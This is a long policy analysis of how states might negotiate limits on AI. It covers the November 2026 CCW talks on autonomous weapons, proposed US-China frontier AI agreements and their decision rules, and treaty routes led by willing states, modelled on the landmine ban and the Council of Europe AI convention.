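The parties had to choose the group's next mandate at a review conference from 16 to 20 November. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, released a draft that called for negotiations on a protocol, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft text by 2028. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, an article in a newsletter sympathetic to a treaty, Schialer had allowed more time than some governments wanted.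 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027.

The United States proposed a non-binding document instead. In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it argued that governments could put such a document into practice without waiting for ratifications and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The experts would have until the end of 2029 to produce a first version and report to the next review conference in 2031. Russia also maintained that existing humanitarian law covered these weapons, according to the legal news site Jurist.

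On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The committee could outvote the objectors, but it could only make a request because the CCW's parties decide for themselves. The phrase "an instrument" also left open whether the result should be binding, so some of the 163 states may have been content with guidelines.

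*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots halfway through the review conference, gives a narrower count. Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. If all 98 were parties to the CCW and had voted for Schialer's draft, they would have had 12 more votes than a two-thirds majority of the full membership required. But the parties decide by consensus, so nobody could call such a vote.

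### Five days in November

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected this. Løvold (2026) had reported a day earlier, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, that Russia would probably object to the custom of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and carried on without them. Their annual meeting the year before had lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks.

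*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what happened to the draft mandate. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a new proposal for a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand.

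During the night, the supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and finally an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text on the screen at about 2:00 on Saturday 21 November, the experts were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both had been removed, and the parties adopted the remaining text.

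The UN's disarmament office has posted the conference's final document, which will carry the number CCW/CONF.VII/11. The table compares the document's mandate with earlier versions, using the accounts by Løvold and 日本時事新聞.

| Point | Earlier text | Adopted text | What the objectors gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | October draft: "negotiate" | "elaborate" | No commitment to treaty negotiations |
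| Product | October draft: a protocol | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Voluntary guidelines remain possible, as the United States wanted |
| Content | Version of about 2:00 on 21 November: "including prohibitions and restrictions" | No such phrase | No promise that the instrument will ban or restrict anything |
| Result due in 2028 | October draft: a draft protocol | A report that recommends, among other things, whether to adopt a binding protocol | A further chance to block binding rules |
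| Meeting time | October draft: 15 days a year | 10 days a year | A third less time for talks, and the number of days the United States had proposed |

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" attracted the most attention. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. But "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, since the General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 when it asked a committee to write the cybercrime convention.

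Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" hurt the majority more. The experts must now discuss whether humanitarian law needs any codification or development at all, so opponents can go on arguing that existing law is enough. The experts must also adopt their report by consensus, so one state can block a recommendation for a binding protocol. If the report includes the recommendation, the parties need consensus again to adopt the protocol.

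The objectors did not get everything they wanted. The United States wanted to move the reporting deadline to 2031, but it stayed at 2028. The experts will now write the instrument itself, not just its elements, and a binding protocol remains possible. They are due to meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027.

### Defeat for the majority, or the price of keeping two powers in the room

Løvold sees the outcome as a defeat for the majority, because consensus turned broad support for new law into a process that the United States or Russia can stop at any time. The order of events supports this view. The treaty's supporters made nearly all the concessions that night, to delegations that were prepared to leave with nothing. Several of the dropped phrases would easily have won a vote.

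The Swiss government, by contrast, called the mandate a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Japan had argued for such patience in 2024, when it told the UN that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if states made them by agreement and all the relevant countries took part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 describes the worry that a protocol without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

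It is harder to judge whether the two powers would have left a forum that could outvote them. The American absence in June suggests that the United States might have, at least under its present government, although an earlier administration stayed in the cybercrime talks under a voting rule. Russia attended the June exchanges without any promise of consensus, and Just Security expects it to join a new UN process, if only to prevent results it dislikes. The consensus rule therefore seems to matter more for keeping the United States in the talks than for keeping Russia in them, although Russia objected more stubbornly on the last night.

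Keeping them there is useful only if they eventually accept limits. After ten years, both have allowed a report on human command and limited operations, but neither has accepted a binding rule. The chemical weapons talks give some reason for patience, since they also began with a mandate that did not include negotiation. But that mandate grew stronger because Washington and Moscow came to want a ban, and there is little sign of such a change on autonomous weapons.

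They also fought hard over a protocol they could have declined to join. They may have expected it to affect them anyway, through pressure from allies or a spreading view that certain weapons are unacceptable. If so, even a protocol without the main military powers would have had value, and the majority lost that value when it gave the protocol up.

On balance, the defeat of the majority explains the text better, and the wish to keep the United States involved is the best defence of the consensus rule that produced it. The report due in 2028 will be a fairer test of that rule. Waiting will have achieved something if the two powers accept specific prohibitions by then, even in a non-binding document. If they block those too, supporters of a treaty will have spent two more years in a forum that could not produce one.

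### How frontier AI differs from autonomous weapons

Many armies can build or buy weapons with autonomous functions, so a protocol among willing states would restrain those states' own forces in any war they fought. A frontier AI treaty without the United States or China would restrain far less of what it was meant to control. The case for seeking the consent of particular states is therefore stronger for frontier AI. But a rule that lets those states block everything would also do more harm, because the other states could achieve less with a treaty of their own.

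Autonomous weapons also fall under an old and detailed body of humanitarian law. This let objectors say that no new rules were needed, but it also gave the experts agreed principles to write down. Negotiators on frontier AI would have no comparable treaty law on how a company may train a model or when it must stop. They would have to invent more of the text, and under consensus everyone would have to accept each new rule.

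Governments may also have more self-interest in limiting frontier AI than in limiting autonomous weapons. A state that gives up an autonomous weapon loses a military advantage, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A model that escapes its developer's control could harm the developer's own country first, so an AI power might want a limit for its own protection, provided its rivals accepted the same one. Compliance could also be easier to verify in some respects, because the largest training runs need big data centres and very large numbers of chips, whereas the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update. Commercial and military competition could still outweigh these advantages.

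Finally, frontier AI lacks an existing forum like the one that hosted the autonomous weapons talks. The CCW covers weapons, and the Conference on Disarmament remains deadlocked. States that wanted consensus would have to build a new body, and they could copy the best features of the chemical weapons talks by keeping it small and including the main AI powers. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states consider requiring consensus only for substantive decisions. Under that rule, Russia could not have held up the agenda on Monday by itself, though it could probably still have struck out "negotiate" on Saturday morning.

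## The case for starting with the United States and China

The smallest forum that could include the main AI powers would have two members, the United States and China. Supporters of this route want the two governments to agree on the core limits on frontier AI first and then bring in other states. Most frontier development takes place in these two countries, so they would have to change their conduct more than any others. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but there was no sign that they had begun to negotiate limits.

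### Why begin with two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the argument in most detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, and want to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In late 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. However many other states joined an American halt, the Chinese company would still catch up in about six months if China stayed out. The figures are rough and a year old, but they explain why supporters seek Chinese consent first.

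The rivalry between the two countries is also the main reason given for not slowing down, at least on the American side. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks slowing down would help China catch up, according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press report (Sedensky 2026). A Chinese promise that American inspectors could check might address that worry, but promises from other governments would not, however many made them.

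Inspections would also be easier to arrange between two governments. Scher and colleagues expect each to suspect the other of hiding chips, so both would want evidence they had gathered themselves. The two governments could bargain over access to data centres without revealing commercial and military secrets to a large conference. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow once the two had a deal, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure or pressured by sanctions. That forecast assumes that both powers take the danger seriously enough to use their influence to address it.

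Talks between two states can be slow, because neither side can outvote the other when they disagree. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear arsenals in 1991, nearly twice as long as the UN's cybercrime talks.

### Adding the chip suppliers

A group of five to ten could include more of the AI chip supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment. A group of seven might consist of the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France.

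The value of adding members depends on the subject of the agreement. The United States and China could set training limits for their own companies and check each other's compliance. A register of new chips would also need the supplier states. The United States could press its allies to take part, but governments that helped design the register would probably run it more willingly.

Under a consensus rule, though, each new member adds another veto. A supplier state might hold up the text to get compensation for lost sales. Taiwan, the largest chip producer, raises a separate problem because China would not negotiate with a Taiwanese delegation as the representatives of a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could stay out of the negotiations but declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

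The United States and China could start negotiating by themselves and involve suppliers before the text is final. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows something similar once the agreement is in force. Its two-member council can invite selected parties to join debates and see sensitive information, but those parties cannot vote.

### Decision rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval, and smaller runs would not. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week. Some near-frontier models of that year had already used more computation than the upper limit allows, so the agreement would effectively halt training at the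 frontier.

An Executive Council oversees the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General carries it out. The council starts with two members, the United States and China. New decisions need consensus, so either member can block a proposal. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions.

Suppose somebody discovers a training method that makes much smaller runs dangerous. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately lower the upper limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> for thirty days. If China then approved the change and the United States refused, the limit would return to 10<sup>24</sup>, even if every other party wanted to keep the lower one.

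The same veto stops either power from relaxing a limit alone, which Scher and colleagues count as a protection against short-term pressure. But safety could still decline during a deadlock. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a company could stay within the limit and train a model that would once have needed nine times as many operations. The draft bans the research behind such progress. If the ban failed, a government that preferred looser limits could in effect get them by refusing to lower the existing ones.

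Challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, also require consensus, so either power could block one on its own territory. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates by having both powers run their own verification, with satellites and intelligence services, and by requiring the technical body to share all its information with them. Even so, either power could presumably block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

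The other parties have no vote. They can report suspected violations, request inspections, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council members agree on it. This seems to override the Vienna Convention's default, so an amendment could bind a party that rejected it.

Washington and Beijing could each stop individual projects in other countries. A training run between the two limits needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either may refuse. A South Korean company, for example, would have to give the technical body's staff its training code and access to its data. The American and Chinese governments, whose companies are its strongest competitors, would then receive information about the run.

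A government that finds these terms unacceptable can stay outside the agreement, though it would lose access to AI chips. The draft also allows parties, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military force against anyone developing superintelligence, including a state that never joined. Such a state would have no treaty duty to tolerate such an attack, and lawyers disagree about whether self-defence can justify one so far in advance.

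### Joining and entry into force

Some of the draft's deadlines run from its entry into force, such as the 120 days for moving large groups of chips into declared facilities. Its articles on governance, revision, withdrawal and duration do not set a threshold for entry into force or a procedure for states to join later.

The Vienna Convention would fill these gaps in ways that favour the founders. If the United States and China were the only negotiating states, Article 24 would bring the agreement into force once both had consented to be bound. Under Article 15, another state could accede later if the treaty allowed it, the negotiating states had agreed that it could, or all the parties later agreed. Without an accession clause or an understanding among the founders, any party could keep a newcomer out. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to take part, so a finished text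 would presumably state explicitly that others can join.

### Other designs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same two training limits but gives far more states a say. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states.

| Matter | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* |
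|---|---|---|
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | The United States and China must both agree | Council members try for consensus for 24 hours, then decide by majority |
| Challenge inspections | The United States and China must both agree | A majority of the council decides |
| Training runs between the limits | American and Chinese inspectors must each approve | The treaty's agency reviews them; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time |
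| Who receives information about declared runs | The technical body and the two governments | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |
| Who pays | Council members | All parties |

If all 15 members voted, eight could keep a stricter limit in force over American and Chinese objections. That would prevent a deadlock between the two and give the rest of the world better terms. But the American government, which rejects global governance of AI, would have to let eight other members decide what its companies may train. The United States and China are therefore more likely to sign an agreement with a two-member council, although a 15-member council would make it easier to get other countries to sign.

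Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, and two co-authors proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. Developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Washington and Beijing would have to concede less at the start than under an immediate halt, because their companies could keep training models as long as the audits found no unacceptable risk.

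The hardest decision would come later, when an institute found a dangerous model. If the American and Chinese institutes both had to agree to a pause, either could block one on its own country's company. If one institute's judgement were enough, each country could halt its rival's companies. Negotiators who adopted this design would need to settle the network's decision rule as carefully as the computing threshold.

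Others would model an agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while the rest promise not to acquire them. An AI version could let the leading powers keep their most capable models and stop dangerous ones from spreading. Both powers might find that easier to accept than a halt. But such an agreement would do little about accidents with the models they kept, and other governments would have good reason to ask why the two most advanced developers faced the fewest limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows language from the nuclear treaty but applies its training ban to the United States and China as well.

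### What the two governments have agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026. Sedensky reports that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

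President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China kept the term AI and promised the exchange "in November 2026". Both governments described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which is much less than a negotiating mandate.

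In a speech in New York that November, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other quickly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), but made no commitment to slow development.

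By early December there was no sign that the promised November round had taken place as a separate meeting. The two countries' new trade board met by video on 13 November, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi then spoke for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. AI was among the subjects, so their governments may regard that conversation as the promised exchange.

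Accounts of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen vary. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails but does not list them. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. That would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not which models companies can train.

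At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position leaves room for a bilateral arrangement, though Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view will be reluctant to give up its lead for a treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would require the United States to do so.

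They also outline how the two powers might build up to a treaty. Joint declarations and work on tracking chips come first, followed by secure communication channels, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. Limits and a formal agreement come later. The incident channel fits early in this sequence, and the understanding on military decisions resembles one of the opening declarations. Advance notice of training runs would be a much stronger sign of progress, because each government would have to reveal something about its companies' plans.

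### If either power walks away

A two-state negotiation ends when one state leaves. The AI dialogue is particularly vulnerable to this because it began within the trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think these restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could strain relations. Trump told Xi there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a treaty would have to outlast both leaders' time in office.

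Signing a treaty would not remove the danger. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

Supporters can reply that either power could defeat the purpose of a frontier AI treaty under any route, so a bilateral start only exposes an existing weakness. This is largely right about the treaty's effect but less convincing about the negotiations, because a UN conference could keep drafting while one power stayed away. The two governments could reduce the risk of bilateral talks stalling by separating AI safety from the trade talks and letting technical experts keep working on verification when political relations are bad.

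### A finished text for everyone else

Other governments would have little chance to change the core terms if they saw them only after the United States and China had agreed, because reopening one clause could upset a bargain that had taken years to reach. This process would be hard to reconcile with Singapore's call for every state to have a meaningful stake, and with China's own warning against "digital hegemony".

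Supporters answer that the two powers could first agree on limits for their own companies and ways to check them, and leave access to AI, cost-sharing and the rules for smaller developers to wider talks. That would be fair, since this first agreement would mostly restrict the states that made it. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further by giving American and Chinese inspectors control over mid-sized training in every member country. That provision would probably have to go first if the agreement is to attract nearly every country.

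A wider council could help, but it would make decisions harder if it decided by consensus. Scher and colleagues prefer few decision-makers so that the agreement can change quickly, and they leave the final membership to negotiation. A promise to add seats by a fixed date would give other governments a reason to join early. The founders could also publish drafts and consult the states they most needed before finalizing the text.

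### The next developers

A deal that covered only the United States and China would restrain today's leading companies while leaving others free to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why they insist on global enforcement. They expect the next developer to take a couple of years to reach the frontier, which would leave little time to bring other governments into a treaty they had no part in writing.

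Developers in other countries could build on existing models. According to Scher and colleagues, by mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing power than the draft's upper limit, and had openly released many of them. Nobody can recall the released models. The draft therefore limits further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, but that limit would not apply in a country that had not joined.

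The best reply is that large-scale training still needs thousands of specialised chips, and few countries can make them. If the suppliers helped track new chips from the beginning, other states would find it much harder to build a large training centre unnoticed. This is a reason to bring the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan into the talks, and reach an arrangement with Taiwan, before the United States and China finish the text. Tracking would offer less protection if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, or if a country outside the agreement already had a large stock of chips.

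## The case for a treaty adopted by willing states and opened to the rest

Governments that do not want to wait for the United States and China can write a treaty themselves, either as a group that already agrees on the aim or through a regional organisation, and then open it to other states. States outside the negotiation cannot block the text, but they are free to ignore it.

Supporters cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which kept its strict terms although the United States refused to join. The Council of Europe's AI convention is closer in subject, but its negotiators weakened the text to win an American signature, and the United States has not ratified it. Neither precedent combines strict terms with the participation of the main powers, and a frontier AI treaty would need both.

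### The landmine ban

Governments first tried to control landmines through the CCW, which works by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened its rules on mines but did not agree on a ban. That October, Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted to go further. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria supplied a draft, and the sponsors held preparatory meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels.

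The sponsors needed to stop opponents from joining the talks and voting the landmine ban down. Ninety-seven governments signed a declaration in Brussels in June 1997 supporting a comprehensive ban. Only states that endorsed it could take full part in the final conference in Oslo that September, while the others could observe.

The United States endorsed the declaration in August and came to Oslo demanding an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay for some obligations, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that protected its anti-tank mines. But the Oslo rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and few delegations supported the American proposals. The United States withdrew them on 17 September, and the conference adopted the text the next day without a vote, less than a year after Axworthy's invitation.

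In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force in March 1999. It allows no reservations, and any state can accede without an invitation. About 160 states now belong to it, and the parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which has never accepted the ban, and their governments wanted to be able to use mines against a Russian invasion. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

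These governments had accepted the ban for years even though Russia had not joined, and changed their minds when the threat from Russia grew. A frontier AI treaty might come under similar pressure much sooner. If a party limited its own AI companies, foreign competitors could overtake them within months, and its government would have to explain why it was keeping the limit.

### How the Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention

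All 46 member states of the Council of Europe had a vote in the committee that wrote the AI convention. Council of Europe (2025), a note from the organisation's treaty office, lists 11 non-members that also took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The European Union had its own seat. China, India and Russia could not take part because they were neither members nor observers, according to *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from the Berlin research institute GPPi.

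*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious work began only in spring 2023. Only states sat in the drafting group. Campaigners and companies could comment on drafts but had little time. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* (Javadi) attributes the exclusion of campaign groups to an American request. Officials told Hoxtell that the exclusion made the talks faster and more candid, after earlier leaks.

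The main dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them by default but let governments exempt them. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mainly to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little domestic authority for anything broader. In early 2024 the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a convention that covered private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

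The United States attended as an observer without a vote, so it could not have blocked a stricter text, but its threat to stay outside was enough to prevent one. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about broad participation than about an ambitious text. They also gave up little by accepting a weaker text, because the EU's own AI Act would regulate companies in Europe whatever the convention required.

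Under the compromise in Article 3, each party must address the risks from private companies but can choose how. It can apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway and the EU have chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. Hoxtell calls this an opt-in and Javadi an opt-out, but either way a government can meet its duty to address these risks with fairly weak measures. It can also change its declaration at any time, so a later American government could extend the obligations to companies without renegotiating the treaty.

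The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree. The final text lets parties exempt national security activities and excludes national defence altogether.

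The gap that matters most for frontier AI drew less debate. The convention generally does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, except for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). A company could therefore train a model far more capable than any existing one, and the convention would mostly not apply until release. Even if every AI power joined, the convention would not be the frontier AI treaty that supporters of this route have in mind.

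### Signatures and ratifications

The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed that day. The convention had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

Besides the EU, 15 members of the organisation have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five of the 11 non-members that took part have also signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

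The EU ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). No other signatory had ratified it by 23 October, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it was not in force in early December 2026.

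Some governments want to change their own laws before ratifying. Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify, but the public consultation on the necessary legislation is scheduled for spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM).

The United States therefore obtained its exception in return for a signature. GPPi considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The concession could still be worthwhile if it brings in Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which supported the American demand and have also signed. So far only the EU has ratified the convention, and its officials knew that the AI Act already met the requirements.

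### Who may join later

The Council of Europe's members and the 11 non-members that took part can sign and ratify at any time. Other states need an invitation to accede. Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers can invite them only after the convention has entered into force, and only with the unanimous consent of the parties.

Suppose the convention enters into force with the EU, Norway, Iceland, Japan and the United Kingdom as parties, and South Korea asks to join. If Iceland alone objects, South Korea stays out, even if it has already changed its laws to comply. The convention is therefore open to the rest of the world only if every existing party agrees. Even with unanimous support, South Korea could not have acceded in 2026, because the convention was not in force.

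This veto is reasonable in a human rights treaty because it lets the parties refuse a government that wants the prestige of membership but continues to use AI for repression. The same clause could be disastrous in a frontier AI treaty, since any one party could keep out China, a key state, over a territorial dispute or a trade quarrel. The landmine treaty's open accession is a better model. If the founders worried about insincere members, they could require every new party to accept inspections from the day it joined.

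### The September call and the Paris Declaration

Two political texts from autumn 2026 show which governments might start such a treaty. The first is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it when it was published on 21 September. It remained open for endorsement, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

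The call proposes that companies accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), committing themselves to a "structured framework for cooperation". Governments and companies are to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings. Developers promise to disclose known risks and build ways to shut down their models, including during training. The signatories will also improve incident reporting and explore whether it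 needs a new mechanism.

| | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| States whose leaders or ministers signed | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
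| Other signatories | European Commission | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Notable absences | The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India | The United States, China, India, Germany, Singapore; Google and Meta |
| Commitment to negotiate a treaty | None | None |

Five states signed both texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Canada and Norway hosted the landmine conferences in Ottawa and Oslo, so their foreign ministries have some experience of this route. Finland signed both AI texts within a year of leaving the landmine treaty.

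The AI texts commit their signatories to less than the landmine governments had promised at a similar stage. In October 1996, 50 governments in Ottawa declared they would work for the earliest possible conclusion of a binding ban, and Axworthy set a deadline. The September call proposes an institution to all UN members, and its signatories do not say they would go ahead without the rest. The Paris Declaration creates a programme of technical cooperation that could continue for years without anyone drafting a treaty.

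Even so, the 24 states that signed at least one of these texts would make a plausible starting group. One government would have to offer to host the talks, circulate a draft and set a date for signature. It would also need an admission test like the Brussels declaration. The existing texts are too general to serve as one, because a government can support "common standards" while opposing any binding limit on its companies. A better test would be a commitment to pass a law requiring outside evaluation of frontier models before release.

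Britain might prefer to work through the G20. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the group. The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so a British effort there would give up the main advantage of starting with willing states.

### A treaty without the main AI powers

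The main objection is that the willing states may not be the ones whose conduct matters. The landmine ban worked reasonably well without the largest military powers because a country that cleared its minefields and destroyed its stockpile made its own people safer, whatever China did. A limit on training frontier models has no such benefit in a country where nobody trains them. The 24 states have some AI developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies.

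Javadi expects a strict UN treaty on AI to meet the same fate as the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. He still prefers a binding treaty with fewer parties to a weak one that suits the great powers, because the binding treaty's members could then work to bring in other states. Supporters have suggested several ways this might happen.

A treaty adopted by willing states could change what governments consider acceptable, including governments that never join. The landmine ban offers some support. The United States, which has not joined, has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so other pressures also contributed. President Trump relaxed the limits in 2020, President Biden restored them in 2022, and in 2024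 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine. The norm seems to have influenced American policy when following it meant giving up little militarily.

A norm on frontier AI would probably be weaker at first than the norm against landmines. Landmine campaigners could introduce politicians to people who had lost limbs, but the worst harms that people fear from frontier AI have not happened, and a very large training run looks much like any other activity in a data centre. GPPi also warns that states outside a treaty can discourage others from joining, with governments following Washington in avoiding the Council of Europe's convention.

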